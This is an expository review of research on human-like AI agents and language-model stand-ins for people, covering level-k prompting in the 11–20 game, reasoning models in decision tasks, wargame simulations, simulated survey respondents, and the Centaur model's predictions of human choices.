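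Nineteen people then watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was human. They chose RLPD with MAQ 39% of the time, compared with 24% for RLPD alone. Viewers who couldn't tell the difference would have chosen the agent about half the time. In a second test, where both videos could show agents, viewers picked RLPD with MAQ as the more human-like 71% of the time and real people 74%. Guo and colleagues treat this as nearly equal to human performance. The 39% is the better guide, because it comes from comparing the agent directly with people, while the rates in the second test come from comparisons with all the other contestants, including some very unnatural agents.

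A person who watched the agent without MAQ open the door wrote that its wrist "performed a weird gesture". MAQ removes many such movements because they aren't in its set of human movement sequences. But reward still determines the order in which the agent uses these sequences, so the agent could combine them in a way no person would.

### Defining "human-like" by what it rules out

Demonstrations raise the question of which people an agent should imitate. Lin (2025) argues in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* that no list of features fits all human behaviour. The argument draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that in some categories, as in a family, each member resembles some of the others but no single feature is common to all. A cautious driver and a reckless one are both human, but an agent that copied one would be a poor copy of the other.

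Lin proposes a "negative definition" of human-like play, in which designers rule out clearly inhuman behaviour and accept the rest, because he finds it easier to say what people don't do. For example, people playing a video game don't shake the camera rapidly or spin on the spot for no reason, because that would be tiring and dizzying. This approach needs no demonstrations and doesn't favour one person's style over another's.

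Lin tested the idea in 14 first-person games. Some agents received a penalty for shaking and spinning. Others received a penalty for returning to any situation from the previous eight steps, which is a more general rule because it doesn't depend on what the controls do. Since the first penalty targeted shaking and spinning directly, it unsurprisingly reduced them by at least 84% in every game. The second reduced them by more than half in ten of the games, but by less than 10% in some others. Lin reports that the second penalty sometimes improved the agents' scores too.

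An agent that stood still would avoid both penalties, because Lin doesn't count staying in the same situation as returning to it. The second penalty could also punish normal behaviour, such as looking left and right before crossing a corridor. A designer can add more rules, but each covers only behaviour that somebody has already recognised as inhuman. Shaking is easy to recognise, but an odd plan made up of ordinary steps might pass every rule.

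Lin's argument is convincing for a video game character, whose behaviour mainly needs to be believable to players. A stand-in has to meet a stricter standard, because it must act as a particular person would. Ann and Ben had different price limits for a lamp, but both limits are plausible for a human, so a shopkeeper could not use any rule against inhuman behaviour to work out which one was Ann's.

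## Language models told to reason as people do

Maia learned from a vast record of human games, but most people who need a stand-in have no such record for the situation they want to study. A language model can act in any situation described to it, so a designer can tell it how people reason and see what it chooses in a new setting. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested whether such instructions make the model predict people's choices better.

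They relied on level-k reasoning, a theory about how many steps ahead people think when their best choice depends on someone else's. A level-0 player follows a simple starting rule. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

### The 11–20 game

In 2012, the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a game that makes these levels easy to see. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

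The obvious starting point is to ask for 20, the largest sum a player can be sure of. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which earns 19 plus the bonus of 20, or 39. If she expects the other player to reason the same way and ask for 19, she should ask for 18 and earn 38. Each further step lowers the request by one, so a player who asks for 17 has probably thought three steps ahead.

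The steps run out at 11. Nobody can ask for less, so the best reply to 11 is to go back to 20. No single request is therefore the best reply to itself, and game theory predicts a mixture of requests in which nobody can gain by changing hers (a Nash equilibrium). Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request that players use must also earn 20 on average. If P(20) is the chance that the other player asks for 20, a request of 19 satisfies this when

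19 + 20 × P(20) = 20, so P(20) = 5%

By the same reasoning, players ask for 19 with a probability of 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20% and 16 with 25%. They ask for 15 the remaining 25% of the time.

About three quarters of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in the equilibrium. Since 30% of the students asked for 18, the best request against this group was 17, which would have earned 23 shekels on average.

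Manning and Horton had the language model GPT-4o play the game 1,000 times without special instructions, and it asked for 19 in 87% of the runs, compared with 12% of the students. Asking for 19 would have earned an average of 20.2 shekels against the students, barely more than the 20 available for certain. The untuned model behaves almost like one person who always thinks one step ahead, but a simulation also needs to represent people who reason differently.

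### Ten instructions and their weights

To get a more varied group, Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts. Seven described players who vary between levels, for example "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." One described a player who takes the largest guaranteed sum, and another described a player who picks lower numbers at random. The last told the model to be Homo economicus, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks. Every prompt also told the model that it was a human with human biases, and nearly all explained what a k-level thinker is. The model first wrote its reasoning about the game and then, in a second step, made its request.

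They ran each prompt 100 times and then looked for the mixture of prompts whose requests came closest to the students'. Each prompt received a weight, its share of the simulated group. Half of the prompts received no weight at all:

| Instruction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vary between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 46.9% |
| Vary between levels 0 and 5 | 33.9% |
| Pick lower numbers at random | 11.4% |
| Take the largest guaranteed sum (level 0) | 6.5% |
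| Vary between levels 0 and 4 | 1.3% |
| The other five | 0% |

The mixture came much closer to the students than the untuned model had, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.3 instead of 2.7.

However, a good fit to the data used to set the weights proves little, as Manning and Horton showed with ten deliberately silly prompts. Each told the model always to pick a particular number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, these prompts matched the students' choices perfectly, although they contain no reasoning. One of the serious prompts has a milder form of this weakness. It tells the model to pick lower numbers at random, which describes what some students did in this game but would make no sense in a game where high numbers win.

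### Games the agents were not fitted to

The better test is whether the same mixture, with the same weights, predicts people in other games. Arad and Rubinstein also tried two variants. In one, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. In the other, every request below 20 pays a flat 17, so a player gives up no more by asking for 15 than by asking for 19. The students asked for 19 far more often in these variants (47% and 40%) than in the original.

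The mixture followed this shift, with a divergence from the students of 0.28 in the first variant and 0.15 in the second, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for the untuned model. The prompts that always picked the same number did worse than the untuned model in both variants, since they could only repeat the pattern from the original game. Prompts that named historical figures or personality types also did worse than it in both. When Manning and Horton fitted the historical figures to the original game, 89% of the weight went to Julius Caesar, but the fitted group still mostly asked for 19.

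These alternatives were easy to beat because the historical figures hardly differed from each other and the fixed numbers couldn't adapt to a new game. A tougher test would compare the level-k prompts with others that also vary and adapt but rest on a different theory of behaviour. Without that test, it's hard to know how much of the gain comes from level-k reasoning.

GPT-4o's training data might also have included accounts of the original experiment, so Manning and Horton made up four new games and recruited people online to play them. Players choose a number from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. The mixture's divergence from the choices of the 955 people who passed the checks was between 53% and 73% smaller than the untuned model's. In two of the games, the mixture predicted these people's choices better than the students' choices in the corresponding 11–20 game did. This is impressive because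 a researcher would normally be glad to have real data from such a similar game.

Manning and Horton then tested it on a much larger scale. They defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it and a few other features. Some games reward players for choosing the same number, and others reward both players if their numbers add up to an even total. They drew 1,500 games at random, and 4,249 people played 1,490 of them, about three people to a game. Because the draw was random, the average results are a fair estimate for the whole family, which is rare in research on simulated people.

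For each choice, the researchers compared the probability that the mixture had given to it with the probability that another method had given:

| Compared with | Probability the mixture gave to people's choices | Games in which the mixture predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 1.54 times as much | 71.5% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times as much | 64.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times as much | 62.2% |
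| All options equally likely | 1.22 times as much | – |

(The cognitive hierarchy model is a relative of level-k reasoning. Its level-0 players choose at random, and each higher level replies to a mixture of all the levels below it.)

Treating every option as equally likely, as in the last row, requires no knowledge of people, yet on average it predicted their choices better than the untuned model, the cognitive hierarchy model or the equilibrium. Measured in logarithms, this method would also have achieved more than half of the mixture's advantage over the untuned model. The untuned model tends to put most of its probability on one number, and this way of scoring penalises confident mistakes heavily. Manning and Horton had already softened the penalty by assuming that players choose at random 20% of the time, and the mixture stayed ahead when they tried other percentages.

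The mixture still predicted people's choices better than blind guessing. About 24% of people chose the option it rated most likely, while a random guess would have been right about 9% of the time. But the mixture did significantly better than guessing under only seven of the 11 bonus rules.

The comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model is less reliable than the others. Manning and Horton added it after seeing the data, and they took the model's one adjustable number from earlier experiments because they had no data for fitting it to these games. They had published their plans for the other comparisons in advance, which is reassuring because both have a financial interest in the company whose software they used for the simulations.

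These are all predictions about groups. Each person played only one game, so nobody can tell whether an agent with a particular prompt would keep making the same choices as a particular person. The steps the agents wrote down also may not be the reason for their choices, since a model's stated reasoning often leaves out part of what led to its answer.

### Whether more structure brings more likeness

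If a few sentences about reasoning help, a more elaborate imitation of human thought might help more. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, tested this with a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100. The winner is the one closer to two thirds of their average. If they pick 20 and 50, the average is 35 and the target is about 23, so 20 wins. With two players the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. Most people don't notice this. In the data Trencsenyi and colleagues used, 12% of students and 38% of professionals at conferences on decision-making picked 0.

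The researchers built 24 agents from two language models, the small Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some agents picked a number straight away, while others predicted the opponent's number before picking their own. Agents were given no character, a short description as an expert or a novice, or a full biography. Half also had to answer three questions taken from a theory of how people decide: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person should do here. The 25th design was a standard economic model of learning.

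Trencsenyi and colleagues expected each addition to bring the agents closer to people, but found no such trend. They scored each design's complexity by adding up its features, and this score had almost no correlation with how far the agents were from people.

Which design matched people best depended on the measure. The researchers converted each guess into a level of reasoning by assuming that level-0 players guess 50 on average and that each further level multiplies this by two thirds, giving 33, 22 and so on. By this measure, the most elaborate Haiku agent's average level was only 0.02 from the human average. But its guesses were spread differently, and would have to move by an average of 16 points on the scale of 100 to match the human distribution. The closest match on this second measure was a Haiku agent that predicted its opponent but had no character and no questions to answer, and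 its guesses were still an average of 14 points away.

Predicting the opponent first brought Haiku's guesses closer to people's in most versions, but took Sonnet's further away in all of them. The three questions usually helped Haiku and made little difference to Sonnet's overall distribution, though they could still greatly change how often it made a particular choice. A Sonnet agent without a character picked 0 in 2% of runs when it answered at once, and in 52% when it went through the questions first. The figure for people was 23%, and no design came very close to it.

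So a designer can't count on a human-sounding procedure to produce the choices people make. Manning and Horton's agents all used one model, so their weights might need to be refitted for another model.

Trencsenyi and colleagues also moved the range of numbers to 100–200 to see whether the agents had learned the game or only its usual form. The simpler designs gave more valid answers, and Haiku gave more than Sonnet. They then subtracted 100 from the new guesses and compared them with the old ones, assuming that people would play the same way in either range. That is doubtful, because a level-1 player, who guesses two thirds of the midpoint, would choose 33 in the original game, well above the lowest number, but 100 in the new game, which is the lowest number. An agent that reasoned like her should change its play, and it would score worse in the comparison for doing so.

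### When models reason for longer

A longer chain of thought might make models more like people, who also think before they act, or it might just make them better at the task. Three studies from 2026 distinguish between these possibilities, each using a different kind of decision.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for two to 15 rounds and then has to say which button is different. Some buttons may be unavailable in each round.

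At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the special one. If the player presses button A and sees red, the chance that it is A rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If she sees green, it falls to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the available button with the highest chance, and to name the most likely button at the end. This strategy succeeds 67.8% of the time.

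The 46 people who finished the experiment succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best models did about as well. To find out where each player went wrong, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence that player had collected. Perfect reasoning with the best choice of buttons would succeed 67.8% of the time, so any shortfall from that figure is due to poor choice of buttons. The rest of the player's losses are due to drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence. People lost 5.8 percentage points by misreading the evidence and 1.5 by pressing the wrong buttons. Models that reasoned at length lost more by pressing the wrong buttons (5.1 points) than by misreading the evidence (2.9 points).

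Eight models played with both short and long reasoning. The longer reasoning reduced their losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points on average, but their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. With short reasoning, their conclusions had been much worse than people's, so the improvement brought them closer to the human level. But they passed that level and became better than people at the part people find hard. At least one model wrote more when choosing buttons than when drawing its conclusion, so a lack of thinking time doesn't fully explain the remaining weakness in button choices.

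A stand-in built from such a model would be misleading in an experiment on how people gather information, because it would ask worse questions than people do and make better use of the answers.

In risky choices, reasoning seems to take models further from people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between pairs of gambles. They compared the choices of both groups with those of a calculator that always picks the higher average payoff. For instance, the calculator would pick a 70% chance of $100, which is worth $70 on average, over a certain $60, while many cautious people would take the $60.

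The models fell into two groups. Models trained to reason behaved much like the calculator, with correlations between 0.86 and 1 for the leading ones. The leading conversational models had correlations with it below 0.5 and were usually a little closer to people, but the highest correlation between any leading model and people was only 0.42. Ge and colleagues compared related versions of freely available models and found that the groups differed mainly because of training in mathematical reasoning. Asking for a one-sentence explanation also tended to make models behave more like the calculator.

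Like the reasoning models, people were not much affected by the order of the gambles or by whether the researchers described them as gains or losses, whereas the conversational models often changed their answers. A conversational model chosen because its average choices looked more human would therefore also be more sensitive to wording than the people in this study were.

The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests. The researchers seem to have chosen these pairs partly to bring out the ways people depart from the calculator. People also looked less decisive than the models, but a group looks undecided when its members disagree, even if each member is certain.

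When the researchers replaced the stated odds of the gambles with a list of past results, every leading model became more like people and less like the calculator, while people moved towards the calculator. A designer could therefore make a model look more human by changing how the task is described, without learning anything about how people would react to the same change.

### Choosing what to aim for

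In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let players choose their own goals, whereas the researchers set the goal in the button game and the gambles. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes contained clues to others. Players were not paid for learning recipes and did not know they would be tested at the end.

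The 175 human players tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them in turn. They succeeded in 40% of their rounds during the game and 64% in the test, which asked for particular potions. GPT-5 and the Chinese model Qwen3 32B were more successful than people during the game because they often found an easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly. They did much worse in the test, which asked for potions they had ignored, so their success during the game was a misleading measure of how well they had learned.

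People also searched in a way that suited their limited memory. Many tried the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on, so they had to remember only their last attempt. No model did this as much. The models had less need to, because they had a written record of every earlier attempt, but they still didn't do it when the researchers shortened that record.

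Molinaro and colleagues then told three of the models to think through each choice step by step. All three became more successful during the game than people, and their results varied less from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most human-like in its choice of goals, now repeated a potion less often than people did and cycled through the whole set more often. GPT-5's choice of goals hardly changed.

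The researchers also told GPT-5 and Gemini that they were university students taking part in the experiment, which had small and inconsistent effects. This may be because the prompt, unlike Manning and Horton's, gave the models an identity without describing how such a student would approach the task.

Centaur did no better. It is a language model that researchers trained further on people's decisions in psychology experiments to predict human behaviour in general. In the potion game, it did worse than people during play and chose its goals differently. Guiomar and colleagues also had it play their button game, where it succeeded only about as often as someone guessing. Learning from human records worked well for Maia, but that model only has to play chess.

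In all three studies, reasoning mainly made models better at the task. Such improvement makes models more like people only while they still perform worse than people. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may already be better than people at more tasks, so they may be less useful to a designer who needs human-like choices.

### Errors that people and models share

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, find more similarity between people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short stories about everyday events, each with a missing word and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often got it wrong. Both usually answered correctly when the soup was on the stove.

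People answered 71% of the questions correctly, and small changes to the questions affected their answers in ways that are hard to justify logically. For example, they did better when a landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby painting (64% compared with 58%), even though someone who is north of a landmark stays north of it when she turns around, whatever the landmark is. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, did worse on the same kinds of question as people did. Across question types, its preference for the right answer correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

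A second group of 70 people retried some of the questions they had got wrong. They tended to make the same mistake again, and some defended it, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both rely heavily on familiar patterns, such as stoves warming soup, rather than on an abstract picture of how the world works. As evidence, they altered the activity of individual units inside models and found that units responding to a story's particular content contributed more to the models' likeness to people than units responding to its logical structure.

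Some of the errors may have another explanation. People usually assume that a storyteller mentions a detail because it matters, so a reader told about a stove may infer that the soup is being heated. That would be a sensible way to read a story, and a model trained on human writing would probably learn it. A stand-in should copy this habit whatever its cause, but the cause affects where else the habit is likely to appear.

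The details of this result fit the studies of longer reasoning well, although the result itself seems to contradict them. Gemma-4-12b matched people best and answered only 61% of the questions correctly. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both matched people less closely. If people answer such questions by recognizing familiar patterns, a model that works through every step will avoid the mistakes it would have to make to match them. But these two models differ from Gemma in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the weaker match.

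A strong model may still help predict people's behavior if researchers look at its reasoning as well as its answers. Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning helped predict which questions people would get wrong, even when the model's own answer was right.

### Experts and simulated players in a wargame

All these tasks take a few minutes and have little at stake. Military planners use wargames to explore how leaders might act in a crisis, and the experts who play them are hard to recruit. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with players simulated by language models. Teams of experts worked through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models made decisions for similar teams.

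The experts and the models often agreed at a high level, but they differed significantly in particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model was used and on whether it decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. These discussions were poor because the simulated players agreed too easily. A real team's decision may depend on who objects and who gives way, so a simulation without serious disagreement leaves out part of what a wargame is meant to reveal.

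Changing the players' characters made no significant difference, even when Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The models they tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better. But Molinaro and colleagues also found that an identity alone had little effect when they told models to be students.

Later wargames have often had models play each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in nearly all the games. He sees signs of human strategic ideas in the models' play, such as the value of making a threat believable, and argues that simulations like this can help analysts if the analysts first check them against how people reason.

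How much such games reveal about people is disputable. The models were trained on a great deal of strategists' writing, so it isn't surprising that they argue like strategists. Leaders in real crises have also feared for their own lives and countries, an experience no instruction can give a model. The frequent use of nuclear weapons might come from the models, from the rules of the game, or from a tendency that human players would share. Having experts play the same crises under the same rules would help distinguish these explanations.

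## Simulated survey respondents and the reasons behind choices

Companies often test a product idea by describing it to a sample of shoppers and asking whether they would buy it, and a language model can fill in the same questionnaire. A company that has some human answers can check whether the simulated ratings match them, but it usually also wants to know what to change. A lower price may help if shoppers reject a sunscreen because it costs too much, but it may only increase their doubts if they aren't sure the sunscreen works. A simulated shopper who gives the right rating for the wrong reason could therefore lead the company to fix the wrong thing.

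### Reasons for and against a sunscreen

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested whether a simulation gets these reasons right. They showed 94 women in India three sunscreen ideas: one with traditional plant ingredients for 499 rupees, one from a dermatologist for 699, and a Korean one for 1,299. Each woman rated from 1 to 5 how likely she was to buy each sunscreen and then wrote why, which produced 282 ratings with reasons.

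The researchers sorted the reasons into seven topics, including price, proof that the product works, natural ingredients, safety and how it feels in daily use. A topic scored +1 if the shopper gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as an objection, and 0 if she did neither. "Too expensive for every day" would be −1 for price. Language models coded the reasons without seeing the ratings.

The researchers describe a shopper's decision in two steps:

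p(Y, Z | D, K, X) = p(Z | D, K, X) × p(Y | D, K, X, Z)

Here D describes the shopper, K her sunscreen habits and X the product. The first factor on the right is the probability that she has the set of reasons Z, and the second is the probability that she gives the rating Y if she has those reasons. Pandey and Jajoo fitted a statistical model of the second step to the women's own reasons and ratings. They then kept this model fixed and replaced the reasons, always testing it on women whose answers they had left out of the fitting. The table shows how far the predicted ratings were from the real ones on average, in points on the five-point scale:

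| What the prediction used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The shopper's own reasons | 0.625 |
| No reasons (every topic set to 0) | 0.918 |
| Human reasons, shuffled among shoppers and products | 1.001 |
| Reasons taken from a simulated survey answer | 1.140 |
| Reasons taken from simulated sceptics, moderates and enthusiasts | 1.013 |
| Ratings taken directly from those sceptics, moderates and enthusiasts | 0.867 |

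The shoppers' own reasons reduced the error by about a third compared with no reasons. Reasons invented by a language model increased it, and were no better than human reasons assigned at random. The direct ratings in the last row did better than the invented reasons, but only about as well as a statistical model fitted without any reasons (error 0.863), although the language model had read what each woman wrote about the other two sunscreens. However, only the statistical model had learned from other women's ratings.

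Picking whichever of three simulated types of shopper best fitted each woman's rating would reduce the error to 0.485. But this requires seeing the rating first, and anyone who picks the best of several guesses that way will look accurate. When Pandey and Jajoo trained programs to pick the type in advance, the results were close to those from averaging all the guesses.

### Selling points mistaken for reasons

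Pandey and Jajoo call the most common failure "concept echoing", in which the language model repeats selling points from the product description as the shopper's reasons. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough, so natural ingredients and a lack of proof both counted as objections. A simulated shopper may instead cite natural ingredients as a reason to buy, because the description presents them as an advantage.

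The results for all 282 ratings fit this explanation. The simulated survey answers included 56% of the topics women gave as reasons to buy, but only 23% of the topics they objected to. When a simulated answer did include the right topic, it treated an objection as an attraction, or the reverse, about a third of the time. A company that relied on these answers would mostly conclude that shoppers liked what it chose to advertise.

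Some of the failure may come from the task, since a woman's age, city and sunscreen habits may not be enough to predict what she will object to. Statistical models trained on the human reasons also predicted most of the topics only moderately well from this information.

The women wrote their reasons after choosing a rating, so they may have been justifying a number they had already given, even though people can often report their priorities accurately. In a later check, Pandey and Jajoo replaced the seven topics with a count of positive and negative reasons, and the error fell to 0.593, slightly lower than with the topics. Most of the benefit of human reasons may therefore come from knowing whether a woman sounded pleased, which is close to knowing her rating.

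Shuffling the reasons doesn't show whether their topics matter, because it moves their positive or negative tone as well. A better control would keep each woman's number of positive and negative reasons but change what they were about. If the predictions stayed just as accurate, the particular topics would not be improving them.

A company that can ask a woman why she would or wouldn't buy a sunscreen can also ask for her rating, so it doesn't need a prediction. Her reasons would be more useful if they helped predict her ratings of other products. Pandey and Jajoo tried a model of this kind but describe it as exploratory and report no scores for it.

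### Training with written criticism

A language model that repeats selling points might improve if its training feedback identified its mistakes, which a numerical reward doesn't do. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* that a score of 0.6 doesn't indicate whether a simulated customer was too polite or too predictable.

Their method, DITTO, adds written criticism. The model first tries to act as a person would, and a judge (another language model) scores the attempt and writes a critique. The model then tries again with the critique in its prompt, and receives a second score. Training makes each attempt more or less likely according to

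A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for the same prompt, including those of the revised attempts. Suppose two first attempts score 0.2 and 0.4, and their revisions score 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so A is about −1.3 and −0.4 for the first attempts and 0.4 and 1.3 for the revisions. The model learns to produce answers like the revisions straight away, so it doesn't need a critique once training is over.

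Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained a fairly small model on ten tasks. One was to choose the wrong answer that a pupil with a particular misunderstanding of maths would give, and another was to pick the reply that best matched a user's earlier posts. The average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.726 with DITTO, so reinforcement learning without the critiques achieved about three quarters of DITTO's improvement.

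The critiques raised the score for matching replies to users from 0.47 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.61. For pupils' mistakes, DITTO scored slightly lower than ordinary training (0.56 compared with 0.58). Many of the tasks had only about 100 test examples, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A higher score doesn't always mean the model is more like a person. Three of the tasks consist of questions about what people in a story know or believe. Real people sometimes answer such questions incorrectly, so DITTO's score of 0.95 on one of these tasks could be above the human level. In another task, the model earns credit for achieving goals in conversation, which would favour a skilled negotiator over a typical one.

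The critiques also came from a language model judge rather than from people. If the judge overestimates customers' patience, its critiques will train the simulated customers to be too patient. Sun, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can have biases. The researchers had training data for all ten tasks, so the results don't show how well DITTO would imitate people on an unfamiliar task.

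### Predicting one choice and playing a whole game

A model can learn from records of human behaviour instead of from a judge. Centaur, which did badly at the potion and button games, learned this way. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They report that Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing models of cognition did, and that it also predicted choices in experiments with new stories, changed rules or entirely new topics.

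These successes and failures are compatible because predicting a person's next choice is easier than acting like a person throughout a game. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two options. One option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap halfway through the game.

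Suppose a player chooses the left option for 55 rounds, notices that the odds have changed, and chooses the right option for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program plays by itself and starts on the left, it will choose left in every round, because it cannot detect that the odds have changed.

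The program predicts so well because it is given the player's real choice after every round, so a mistake in one round doesn't affect the next prediction. Chalamish and colleagues gave their students' agents similar help in the lottery, where they carried out the student's bet instead of the agent's. A simulation that replaces the student has no real bets to use in this way.

When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play the game with the swap, it adapted only weakly and in some runs never switched. The ordinary language model Centaur was based on had predicted choices less accurately but adapted better when it played alone. The choices in the prediction test came from a standard mathematical model of learning rather than from people, so this is only indirect evidence about human players.

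In a second game, people tend to try the less promising of two options more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual human choices about as well as a model designed for such games. But when Centaur played alone, it didn't show this difference, which the experiment was designed to measure.

Namazova and colleagues also tried a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. The player has to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and also played more like people. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. Its developers' results on new tasks therefore don't guarantee that it will work on others.

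### Following one person from task to task

Centaur's training data don't link the same person's choices in different experiments, so Centaur could not learn whether someone who gambles boldly also bargains boldly. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that include this link. They gave 601 people tasks from two of four categories: learning which option gives the highest reward ("bandit" tasks), making trade-offs that involve risk or delay, finding patterns, and dealing with other people. The public version of the data covers 591 people and 261,551 decisions.

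Their model, Cross-Centaur, uses a person's choices in one task to predict what that person will do in another. It generally predicted people better than the researchers' version of Centaur, a smaller language model that they trained on the original Centaur's data. They didn't compare Cross-Centaur with the original.

To check whether Cross-Centaur was using information about the individual, they replaced her record with someone else's record from the same task. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much more probability the model gave to a person's choices when it had her own record:

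| Task predicted | Record from another task in the same category | Record from a different category |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Trade-off | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Finding patterns | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Dealing with others | 3.7% | 0.5% |

Asano and colleagues conclude that the model uses information about the individual that carries over between tasks. That conclusion is reasonable for related tasks, especially those involving risk or delay. But when the record came from a different category of task, the model did hardly better with the person's own record than with a stranger's. On bandit tasks, it did slightly better with no record than with the person's own record from another category. Knowing how someone gambles may therefore help predict how she will handle another gamble, but these results give little reason to think it will predict how she bargains.

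The researchers also left each of the 12 tasks out of the training in turn. Cross-Centaur predicted choices in the left-out task better than their version of Centaur for nine tasks and worse for three. Most of the differences were small. The largest improvement was in the ultimatum game, where Cross-Centaur gave about 5% more probability to people's answers.

In one bandit task, the number of points each person lost through poor choices correlated strongly (0.84) with the loss implied by the model's predictions, so the predictions broadly separated better players from worse ones. But the predicted losses varied less than the actual losses. A simulated population based on these predictions would have too few very good and very bad players, even if its average was correct.

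### The same choice with different weights

All these tests compare choices or the probabilities of choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked at how much weight language models give to price and quality when they choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They assume that a product with quality q and price p is worth

u = α_Q q − α_P p

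to the buyer, where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. According to a theory that Shleifer developed with other economists, the situation changes these weights. Someone who thinks of jam as a treat pays more attention to quality, and someone who is restocking the cupboard pays more attention to price.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a fancy jam costs $3 more than the standard one, and a shopper values the extra quality at $2, so she buys the standard jam. When she is treating herself, price matters half as much to her, so the extra $3 counts as $1.50 and she buys the fancy jam. A language model might make the same switch by keeping the full weight on price and adding $1.50 to the value of anything fancy, which raises the value of the extra quality to $3.50. If the price difference rises to $3.80, the shopper still buys the fancy jam, because $3.80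 counts as $1.90, which is less than $2, but the model switches back to the standard jam, because $3.80 is more than $3.50.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov had 12 models choose between versions of 100 products, and varied a short description of the situation, such as whether the buyer had earned a treat or was making an ordinary purchase. All 12 chose the expensive version more often when the description suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, and on average they were more than twice as likely to do so. This change is in the same direction as in research on people.

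The researchers then varied price and quality to estimate how much weight each of the ten models with the necessary data gave to them. With five pairs of descriptions, this made 50 combinations of model and description pair. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of these combinations. Both changes went the wrong way in 12%, and only one went the right way in the other 62%. If each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random, both changes would have been right in about 25% of cases.

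All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality, and doubling the expensive product's price relative to the standard one reduced how often they chose it by 15 percentage points on average. But the situation didn't consistently change how they weighed price against quality in the way the theory predicts. When four of the models reasoned at length before choosing, they all showed the predicted pattern for the descriptions that told the buyer what to focus on, but not consistently for the other descriptions.

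No people answered these questions, so the human side of the comparison comes from the theory and earlier experiments. If people's weights don't change as the theory predicts, the models may be more like people than they appear. Giving human shoppers the same products, descriptions and prices would settle this.

### When matching choices is enough

Some critics think that matching people's choices can't show that a model is human-like. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to becoming a model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanisms of thought and could probably fit any data with regular patterns, even data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that evidence about what a system does has to be combined with evidence about how it does it, and that artificial neural networks differ fundamentally from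 human brains.

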